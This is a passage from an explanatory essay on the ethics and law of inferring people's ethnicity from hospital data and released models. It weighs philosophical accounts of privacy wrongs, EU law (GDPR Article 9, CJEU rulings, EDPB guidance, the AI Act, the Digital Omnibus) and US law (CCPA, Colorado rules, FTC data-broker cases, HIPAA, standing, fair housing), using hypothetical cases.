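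Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, connects the two kinds of wrong through the idea of illicit reasons. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse for an illicit reason, such as race. Schneider proposes that a privacy violation is a belief or piece of knowledge about someone that rests on illicit reasons. The wrong would then occur earlier, in the firm's belief about Carol rather than in its rejection of her. Schneider also warns that using privacy to prevent discrimination can add burdens for the people most at risk of it. Carol, for example, might have to keep hiding her ethnicity to stay protected.

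### Racial classification as a wrong

A more radical objection is that nobody should assign other people to racial or ethnic categories. The categories came from politics and history, and governments have often used them to decide who could live where. A classifier's label looks like a discovery about Carol, although she had no say in the categories or in which one she was assigned. The objection applies even if the label is correct and the firm does nothing with it.

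Engelmann and Nissenbaum make a narrower criticism that supports part of this. They use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex idea to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it. The hospital's model reduces ethnicity to a code that a clerk may have chosen, so at best the firm has predicted how a hospital would have coded Carol. Better data would weaken this criticism but would not satisfy someone who objects to classification itself.

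A serious problem for the radical view is that audits for discrimination, such as Airbnb's, also classify people. A defender of the view could accept such audits as justified exceptions, especially if the company publishes only totals and does not attach labels to accounts. Asking people to describe themselves avoids the problem, but it fails when the law forbids the question or many people decline to answer. The objection to classifying people is most convincing against labelling a named person without asking her, as the firm did to Carol.

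### Verdicts on the hospital and the firm

None of these writers discusses a case like Carol's, so the table applies their arguments to it. The columns show whether the hospital or the firm did something wrong under each account, assuming the firm has not yet acted on its guess.

| Account | Hospital publishes the model | Firm guesses correctly | Firm guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz | No, if it obtained the data legitimately | No | Doubtful |
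| Rumbold and Wilson | Probably not | Yes, if it has reason to think she keeps her ethnicity private | Unclear |
| Munch | Depends on the risk of misuse | Possibly | Possibly, because of the inquiry |
| Contextual integrity | Yes, if it breaks the terms on which patients gave their data | Yes | Probably |
| Predictive privacy | Only by enabling others | Yes, if unequal treatment could result | Yes, on the same condition |
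| Group privacy | Yes, if it exposes the group to harm | Yes | Yes |
| Discriminatory use | No | No | No |
| Classification as a wrong | Partly, because it makes labelling easier | Yes | Yes |

If the firm then rejects Carol because of its guess, the rejection can be wrong under all of these accounts, though Mainz would say that the wrong lies in using the inference.

The verdicts also depend on the purpose. Suppose a clinic used the same bill and model to invite Carol to a Spanish-language screening programme. Contextual integrity might allow this, since doctors routinely consider ethnicity, and the use would be hard to call discriminatory. Rumbold and Wilson would still see an infringement if the clinic had reason to think Carol keeps her ethnicity private, but the medical benefit might outweigh it. Someone who objects to classification itself would still object. The clinic could avoid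 the problem by inviting everyone and letting them choose a language.

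## European law on inferred ethnicity and released models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. How far it restricts inferring ethnicity depends on whether an inferred ethnicity gets the extra protection the GDPR gives sensitive data, and on whether a released model or dataset counts as personal data.

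The GDPR would not normally apply to a hospital in Texas, so suppose instead that Dana's hospital is in Madrid and records her ethnic origin as Latin American. Carol, who is also of Latin American origin, lives in Valencia and has never been a patient at the hospital.

### Article 9 and the word "revealing"

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. The article also protects other kinds of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It has ten exceptions, which include explicit consent, medical care and data that the person has "manifestly made public". An organisation that relies on an exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. A shop can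 keep a customer's address on the basis of a contract alone, but it also needs an Article 9 exception to keep a record of her ethnicity.

The hospital's field for ethnic origin clearly falls under Article 9. A surname or a hospital bill does not state anyone's ethnicity, so it falls under the article only if data can "reveal" a fact that someone has to infer. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read Article 9 broadly in three judgments, though none concerned ethnicity.

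*OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission posted the declarations online. Each declaration named the declarant's spouse or partner, and a name often shows whether someone is a man or a woman. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could work out the declarant's sexual orientation from it by "comparison or deduction". Article 9 protects data "concerning" sexual orientation and data "revealing" ethnic origin. The Court accepted that "concerning" might suggest a closer link than "revealing", which naturally includes indirect clues. Its reasoning therefore applies even more easily to ethnicity.

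*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) arose because Germany's competition authority restricted Meta's practice of combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites. The Court held that a record of a visit to a website can be sensitive data if it reveals information that Article 9 protects, regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company wanted it.

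In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that a customer's name, delivery address and the medicine ordered were health data, even though the medicine was only probably for that customer. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought that such orders reveal too little about a customer's health to count as health data, since people also buy medicines for others or just in case.

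If a tenant-screening firm infers from a hospital bill Carol published that she is of Latin American origin, that label is almost certainly special category data, even if it is wrong. The firm could not rely on the exception for data made public, because Carol did not publish her ethnicity. In *Meta*, the Court said that a person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data public.

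### Whether every surname is sensitive

The obvious objection is that a name and an address are enough to deduce something about ethnicity, as BISG does in the United States. If every such clue counts as sensitive, a pizzeria would need each customer's explicit consent to write down a delivery address, because Article 9 has no exception for ordinary contracts. The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that almost any personal data can lead to sensitive inferences, and that the law should regulate data according to harm and risk instead of singling out sensitive categories.

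One way to narrow the rule is to look at purpose. Britain kept Article 9 when it left the EU, and guidance from its regulator, the ICO, has treated a surname as special category data only when an organisation uses it to infer ethnicity, for example to aim advertising at an ethnic group. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with *Meta*, where the company's aim did not matter. Another way is to require a minimum confidence. *Lindenapotheke* shows that a probable inference can be enough, but the Court gave no figure, so it is unclear whether a 55% guess would count.

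A customer list may also be legally different from the data in the three cases, because a surname is related to ethnicity only statistically, whereas a partner, a medicine and a visit to a website about a protected topic are each directly connected with the protected fact. The most workable reading is that a list of names stays outside Article 9 until someone uses it to work out people's ethnicity. The Court has not adopted that reading, so a cautious company cannot rely on it.

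The dispute matters less to hospitals, whose records Article 9 already covers as health data, than to a bank or retailer that deletes the ethnicity column from a dataset and assumes the remaining columns are ordinary personal data.

### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), before these judgments, that European law gives people too little control over the conclusions others draw about them. In *YS* (C-141/12, 2014), for example, the Court held that Dutch officials' legal analysis of a residence application contained the applicant's personal data but was not itself personal data. The applicant could see the facts the officials had used, but had no right under data protection law to see their reasoning.

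Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right covering inferences that are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and invade privacy or damage a reputation. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and how accurate and reliable the data and methods are. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

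The firm that screened Carol would struggle to justify its conclusion about her. A hospital bill is a poor basis for judging a tenant, her ethnicity is irrelevant to whether she will pay the rent, and the white-box attack is often wrong. Carol could object whether or not the model had learned from her record, because the right concerns the firm's conclusion about her. But she would first have to learn of that conclusion.

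The EU has not adopted this right. Since the Court's judgments, Article 9 has prohibited most inferences about ethnicity by default. The proposed right would add more protection for traits the article doesn't list, such as being poor, and for cases where an exception allows an organisation to infer ethnicity but no rule requires the inference to be accurate.

### When a trained model is personal data

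A model trained on personal data may be anonymous, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), but regulators have to decide case by case. The EDPB is the body in which the national regulators agree common positions. The Irish regulator put the question to it in September 2024. Some developers had argued that the GDPR stops applying once training ends, because a model's weights are numbers that describe no one in particular.

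A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training set, the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract her personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. These two routes roughly correspond to white-box and black-box attacks. A regulator must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model on the open internet may need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only employees can reach. The EDPB suggests testing for attacks including attribute inference and membership inference, but warns that a good result is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

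If the hospital's model fails this test, publishing it is a further use of patients' personal data, and the hospital needs a legal basis for that use. A company that runs the model should also check that the hospital developed it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the hospital broke the law when training it, but the GDPR still applies to any personal data that users enter into it.

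The EDPB's opinion does not analyse special category data. It only restates the ban in Article 9 and the Court's statement in *Meta* that the ban covers a whole dataset if it contains at least one sensitive item and the items could not be separated when they were collected. It does not explain what a hospital should do if its model reveals patients' ethnicity but nothing else about them.

It is also unclear how the test applies to population patterns. If an attacker queries the model and correctly infers Dana's ethnicity, he has obtained personal data about someone in the training set. On a literal reading of the opinion, the model would then count as personal data, even if it had learned only a general pattern and would have given the same answer without her record. The same inference about Carol would not have this effect, because she was not in the training set.

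### Data that are anonymous only to some people

Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, complained that the agency had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

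The Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The agency still had to name Deloitte, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. Similarly, coded patient records could be anonymous for an independent research institute but remain personal for the Madrid hospital that sent them.

This helps much less with an open release, because anyone might download the data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, lists investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, criminals and unethical companies among those a publisher may have to consider. The board advises against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. That weakens Francis and Wagner's argument that few attackers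 would bother with a small number of reliable guesses. A contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and a licence can support technical protections but can't replace them.

Under the draft's three criteria, no record should contain a unique combination of values, and nobody should be able to link the data to other records about the same person or draw certain inferences. Data that meet all three are anonymous; otherwise they need further analysis. A file like the Texas one would probably fail the first criterion, since its mix of age band, ZIP code, diagnosis and exact charges must make many records unique. If even one person remains identifiable, the publisher must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the anonymous part separately.

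### Population patterns under the draft Guidelines

The data fail the inference criterion only if an inference is both "specific" and "meaningful". An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, must rely on the released data, and must be one that nobody could have drawn from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

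Data can therefore support inferences about a population and still be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank then rates an applicant who was never in the records a high risk because she has those attributes. The rating is personal data about her, but it does not make the loan records personal data.

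The same approach applies to people in the dataset, which settles the doubt about Dana. Ideally, the publisher traces how someone would reach the inference. If the model is too opaque for that, the publisher can apply the counterfactual test from the BISG dispute by producing the release with and without the data relating to Dana. If the inference works in the same way from both versions, it does not count against the release.

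The criterion therefore does not count patterns that are new to the attacker, such as those the Texas network revealed to an attacker with few records of his own. It does not address Cormode's objection that a release can make people's secrets easy to guess without using their records.

One unsettled detail is how to treat an inference that is possible in both versions but more certain in one. Suppose a table reveals Dana's ethnicity because all 30 patients in her group share it. Without her record, the table would show 29 out of 29, which supports a very good guess about her but not certainty. A footnote in the draft suggests asking whether the release changes someone's belief enough to affect how they would act. The answer would differ between a landlord, who may act on a guess, and a court, which may not.

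It is also uncertain whose records the publisher must remove. It must leave out all data relating to the person, and the EDPB says elsewhere in the draft that information about a relative can relate to someone if an organisation uses it to evaluate that person. If Dana's sister lives at the same address, a careful publisher might have to remove both women's records. A narrower problem is that a footnote describes the population at large as a group about which information is extrapolated from a sample. Read strictly, this would exclude a census, which counts everyone, although the with-and-without comparison would work just as well for one.

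The EDPB also requires the attack to be reasonably reliable, meaning accurate enough for someone to single people out and treat them differently. In its example, an outsider correctly infers one employee's salary from a company's data but cannot tell which of his guesses is right, so the criterion is not violated. Membership inference can violate it if being in the data reveals something about a person, as with a model trained only on patients from one ethnic group.

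### The hospital model under both answers

The next table applies the judgments and the draft Guidelines to the Madrid hospital.

| Data | Personal data? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's patient records | Yes | Yes |
| A released model that gives away some patients' own records | Yes | Yes, because the records concern health and ethnicity |
| A released model that has learned only population patterns | Probably not | No |
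| A firm's guess about Dana's ethnicity | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A firm's guess about Carol's ethnicity | Yes | Almost certainly |

If the Madrid model behaved like the Texas network, it would be hard to classify as personal data or not, because the deletion test pointed mostly, but not conclusively, to population patterns. If even one patient had been exposed through her own record, and an attacker could have relied on the result, the model would be personal data. Training with differential privacy at a small ε would strengthen the hospital's case that it is not.

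If the model is anonymous, Carol has no claim against the hospital under the GDPR for publishing it. The GDPR still applies to the firm, which needs an Article 9 exception to infer her ethnicity and probably has none. She can ask to see her data, demand that the firm delete it, and complain to a regulator. These remedies depend on her knowing that the firm exists and on a regulator being able to enforce the law against it.

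Discrimination law can protect people even if nobody has made a guess about them individually. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at a normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained. The Court held that the EU's Race Equality Directive could protect her too, since she suffered from a measure imposed because of the district's ethnic makeup. The directive also covers housing available to the public, so Carol could challenge a rejection based on her supposed ethnicity, even if the firm had guessed wrong.

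### The AI Act's ban on classifying people by race

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

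The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can label face photos by race to check that a training set includes enough people from each group. It also exempts categorising biometric data in law enforcement, but a separate EU directive allows police to process data revealing ethnic origin only when strictly necessary, and bans profiling that leads to discrimination on that basis. It would therefore be harder to say whether a system like the one in Sanmenxia would be legal in Europe if police ran it than if a shopping centre did.

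Most of the inferences in the hospital case fall outside the ban, because names, addresses, diagnoses and bills are not biometric data. A company that releases a disease detector does not break the ban merely because the detector's representation contains information about race, since the detector's purpose is to find disease. Someone who attached a probe to the detector and used the result to sort patients by race would come much closer to breaking the ban, although a chest X-ray may not count as biometric data.

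### Using ethnicity to correct bias

Article 9 can make fairness audits difficult, because an auditor who imputes ethnicity to look for discrimination creates special category data. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Providers had to restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it afterwards, and show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work.

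In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this permission as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the permission would extend to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI. The Madrid hospital could then rely on it even if its model were not high-risk. The EDPB and the EDPS asked lawmakers to limit the permission to cases where the use is strictly necessary and the possible harm from bias is serious enough. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, restored the condition of strict necessity in its negotiating text.

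The institutions reached a compromise on 6 May 2026, and the member states confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the changes took effect in July. They make it easier to find a lawful basis for an audit, but the hospital must still obtain data on its patients' ethnicity. If it has never asked them, it would have to guess, and it could struggle to show that guessing is strictly necessary when it could ask.

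### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

The part of the package that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited most of Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly. That would have largely reversed *OT* for ethnicity, and a firm could have argued that Carol's bill revealed nothing about her origin. The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal later that month.

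The published proposal would still have narrowed the definition of personal data by specifying that information is not personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. Member states opposed this change from February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's removal from an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June the Council's presidency had written five compromise texts and proposed changes to 14 articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

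The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU summarises the exception as applying only if the organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material. Under the Commission's text, a developer who found such data would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

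The Madrid hospital could not use this exception for its ethnicity field, because it included the field on purpose. A company that trained a model on millions of web pages could use the exception for posts that happen to mention someone's origin. But keeping ethnicity out of the outputs would be difficult, since a model can often infer it from the remaining data. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

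The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that it also includes new safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data in AI training. A new Article 88 bis would allow organisations to process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a legitimate interest. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that many AI companies already rely on this basis, though its legality has been disputed. Article 88 bis would not lift the ban in Article 9, so a company that trained a model on people's ethnicity would still need an exception to that ban.

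The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that it adds no real safeguards, because the right to object that it mentions already exists. The group also says that Germany supported the text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because the German government had wanted a study of the effects first. Rudl's account is more specific about the vote and is probably right.

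None of this is law yet, and Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it remain in force until the institutions agree. Talks between them can begin only when Parliament has agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. In early October, Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy.

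## United States law on sensitive inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and so no equivalent of the EU's default ban on inferring ethnicity. Federal law protects particular kinds of records, such as medical files, credit reports and census answers. State privacy acts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and civil rights law cover some of the rest.

A Republican bill in Congress, the SECURE Data Act, would set a national data privacy standard and replace 22 state laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Critics say this would weaken protections in states with stronger laws, such as California. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that supporters presented the bill as an alternative to Europe's regulations at a House hearing in June 2026.

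### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete personal information that larger businesses hold about them, and stop its sale. Personal information includes "inferences drawn" from other data to build a profile of someone. In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), the California Attorney General concluded that the act covers information collected about a person, not only from that person, so a business cannot withhold inferences it generated itself on the ground that it did not "collect" them.

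A 2022 opinion by California's attorney general interprets the California Consumer Privacy Act as covering inferences. A business must disclose an inference if it drew it from the kinds of data the act lists, such as names, addresses, purchases or locations, and uses it to predict something about the person. A shop that looks up a customer's full ZIP code to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, doesn't have to disclose it. But if a shop in Fresno runs BISG on its customer list and labels a customer as probably Hispanic, that customer can ask to see the label, even if the shop got her address from a public property record. The shop can keep its formula secret. Courts give the attorney general's opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

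Since 2023, Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of data that reveals their racial or ethnic origin. This right does not apply if the business does not intend to infer anything about them, so it does not cover an ordinary list of surnames. European law has not settled whether a business's purpose matters in this way.

The act excludes public, aggregate and deidentified information. A hospital bill that Carol posts online is public, but a label that a business infers from it is still personal information. A table or model that identifies nobody can fall outside the act, no matter how much it helps others guess people's ethnicity. The act then applies only when a business uses the table or model to label someone.

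A 2024 amendment specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This clearly covers a chatbot that outputs someone's address, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that outputs only a patient's likely operation, leaving an attacker to infer the patient's ethnicity.

The act exempts nonprofits, government bodies and many medical records, so it would rarely apply to a hospital's release. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, and state officials enforce the rest.

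### Colorado and other states

Colorado explicitly regulates "sensitive data inferences", which the law firm ZwillGen describes as inferences from personal data that indicate a sensitive fact about someone, such as their racial or ethnic origin. Under *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-6.10*, a business needs consent to use such an inference unless its disclosed purpose is obvious to a reasonable consumer and it uses the inference only for that purpose, shares it with nobody and deletes it within 24 hours.

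An online shop could therefore estimate its customers' race, check whether some groups wait longer for deliveries, and delete the individual estimates the same day, but only if customers would expect this. A company that sells lists of likely Hispanic customers could not use the exception, because it shares the inferences. Colorado also exempts health information that hospitals hold under federal privacy rules, according to Husch Blackwell's *Analyzing the Colorado Privacy Act Final Rules* (2023).

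Most other state acts, including those of Virginia, Connecticut and Texas, require consent to process data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. That word comes from European law, and these statutes do not specify whether it covers statistical guesses. Utah and Iowa require only notice and a chance to opt out. Maryland's act, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent. Washington's health data law expressly covers inferred health information but not inferred race.

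### The FTC's cases against data brokers

The FTC can act against unfair business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this power against data brokers, which buy and resell personal information.

Mobilewalla, a broker of phone location data, inferred race from where people worshipped. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, alleges that the company helped clients target groups including "Hispanic churchgoers". In June 2020 it also published a report on the race of people who had protested over the death of George Floyd. It estimated their race from the places of worship their phones had visited before. An employee explained that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". The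 report gave only totals, but the company had to guess each phone owner's race to calculate them.

One count alleged that sorting people by sensitive characteristics was itself unfair. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the charges about selling location data without proper consent but rejected this one. He compared the brokers to a private detective who watches someone enter a church and concludes that the person is religious. In his view, if the detective obtained the facts lawfully, he may draw the conclusion and sell it. Ferguson's argument resembles Mainz's Inference Principle, though he adds that a company that needs consent for the data also needs consent for conclusions drawn from it.

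The comparison does not account for scale. A detective can follow only a few people, whereas Mobilewalla estimates that it collected more than two billion advertising identifiers between January 2018 and June 2020. But Ferguson became the FTC's chair in January 2025, which made further charges of this kind less likely.

The FTC accused another broker, Gravy Analytics, and its subsidiary Venntel of selling lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship (FTC, 2025). Final orders in January 2025 barred Gravy and Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data. The Gravy order also protects data about visits to services for people of particular racial or ethnic backgrounds (FTC, 2024), with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

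The third broker, Kochava, sold ethnicity data directly. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) describes profiles that linked people's names and addresses to their ethnicity. Kochava advertised profiles of more than 300 million people in the US. It assembled the profiles from other brokers' data, so the ethnicity entries may have been either recorded or inferred.

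A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint against the data broker Kochava over its sale of sensitive location data in 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a significant risk of concrete harm, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024), he let an expanded complaint proceed, accepting that selling such data might be unfair because it deprived people of privacy and exposed them to further harm. Kochava settled without admitting the allegations, and the court entered the settlement on 25 June 2026, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026*.

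The central ban in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) for that settlement covers data on visits to sensitive places, but not the ethnicity field in a profile. It also protects fewer places than a 2024 order against the broker X-Mode. Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* quotes both definitions, and only the older one includes associations that serve people of a particular racial or ethnic origin. The ban would therefore stop Kochava from selling data on visits to a Hindu temple, but not on visits to a secular Indian cultural association. All three brokers settled, so these cases produced no final ruling on whether inferring race is unfair.

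### Race in deidentified health data

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, restricts how hospitals and insurers share patient records, but not records they have deidentified. A hospital can deidentify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, exact dates and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Alternatively, it can have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

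Race and ethnicity are not among the 18 identifiers, so a hospital could publish a record showing that a 54-year-old Hispanic woman in the area whose ZIP codes begin with 782 had her gallbladder removed in 2025. The rule protects patients from being identified but does not limit what a dataset reveals about a group.

HIPAA's deidentification rules were written for records and do not mention model weights. A language model that outputs a patient's name and diagnosis is plainly not deidentified. In the attack on the Texas network, however, the attacker already knows whose record he has and uses the model only to infer the patient's ethnicity. A hospital could reasonably argue that such a model does not identify anyone. HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue.

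### Proving harm and causation

To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names, and had put similar alerts in the files of 8,184 other people.

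The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses, including Ramirez, could sue for damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen theirs. By that reasoning, Carol probably could not sue in federal court if a firm inferred her ethnicity and only stored the label.

Carol's case would be stronger if the firm sent the label to a landlord, but disclosure would help her less than it helped Ramirez. The Court compared the false alerts in his case to defamation, because calling someone a possible terrorist damages their reputation in a way that calling them Hispanic does not. Carol could instead complain that the firm disclosed a private fact, but that claim traditionally requires wide publicity. Her case would be much stronger if she lost a flat because of the label. State courts can set their own rules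 on standing, but most state privacy acts let only officials sue.

She must also show that the defendant caused the injury. In the first Kochava ruling, the judge objected that the facts someone could infer from location data were generally available by other lawful means, according to MediaPost's *Kochava Fights To Keep FTC Privacy Complaint Hidden From Public*. A hospital could make the same argument about a model it released if a person's name and address would have revealed their ethnicity anyway.

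Averages from experiments may not settle the matter either. In Jayaraman and Evans's tests, an attacker with 500 patient records correctly flagged about 39 Hispanic patients in his top 100 without the model and 62 with it. At least 23 of the 62, or 37%, would not have been flagged without the model. But a civil plaintiff normally has to show that her account is more likely true than not, and a minimum of 37% doesn't show that. Carol could offer stronger evidence by running BISG on her own name and address. Because her married surname hides her ethnicity, the result could show that the firm would probably have missed her without the model.

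### Discrimination law

Civil rights law avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to the decision, however the decision-maker learned or guessed someone's race. Ferguson himself notes that using inferred race to choose employees or tenants might violate the Civil Rights Act or the Fair Housing Act. A person who is refused an apartment also has a concrete injury and does not have to trace the guess to a particular model.

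A discrimination claim can survive even if the person accused was wrong about the victim's origin. In 2007 the federal appeals court that covers Texas allowed a case to proceed on behalf of a car salesman born in India whose colleagues had abused him as if he were an Arab. Other courts have been less willing to protect people in this situation.

Proving why the landlord said no is harder. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law at issue in *TransUnion*, can help. It covers companies that compile reports on people for landlords, lenders and employers. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a report must tell her so and name the company, and she can then ask to see her file. If it lists her as Hispanic, she has evidence that the landlord may have known. But discrimination law gives her no claim merely because someone has inferred her ethnicity.

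### The San Antonio hospital

Suppose the San Antonio hospital, a nonprofit, publishes its model's weights, and the tenant-screening firm uses them to infer that Carol is Hispanic. The firm reports this to a landlord in Houston, who rejects her. The table shows how the main laws would probably apply.

| Law | Hospital publishes the weights | Firm labels Carol | Landlord rejects her because of the label |
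|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Allowed if the weights identify no patient | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Texas privacy act | Hospital is exempt | Mostly gives way to credit reporting law | Little effect |
| FTC Act | Generally does not reach nonprofits | Weak case if the firm obtained its data lawfully | Weak case |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Does not apply | Carol can see her file and dispute a wrong label | Landlord must tell her about the report |
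| Fair Housing Act | No violation | No violation by the label alone | Violation |

The FTC Act would cover a for-profit hospital, but the FTC would probably not object to the release alone. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes an FTC official who argued against condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

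Texas also bars people from re-identifying patients in medical data without legally required consent, but the firm already knew who Carol was, so it did not re-identify her. Since January 2026, another Texas law has banned developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It could apply if the firm made the labels to help landlords avoid Hispanic tenants, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

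As a patient, Dana could complain to federal health officials that the hospital had published information from her record. If she sued under state law for breach of confidence, she might have to show that using her record made a difference. The hospital could cite the deletion test on the Texas network to argue that an attacker would probably have inferred her ethnicity even if she had never been its patient.
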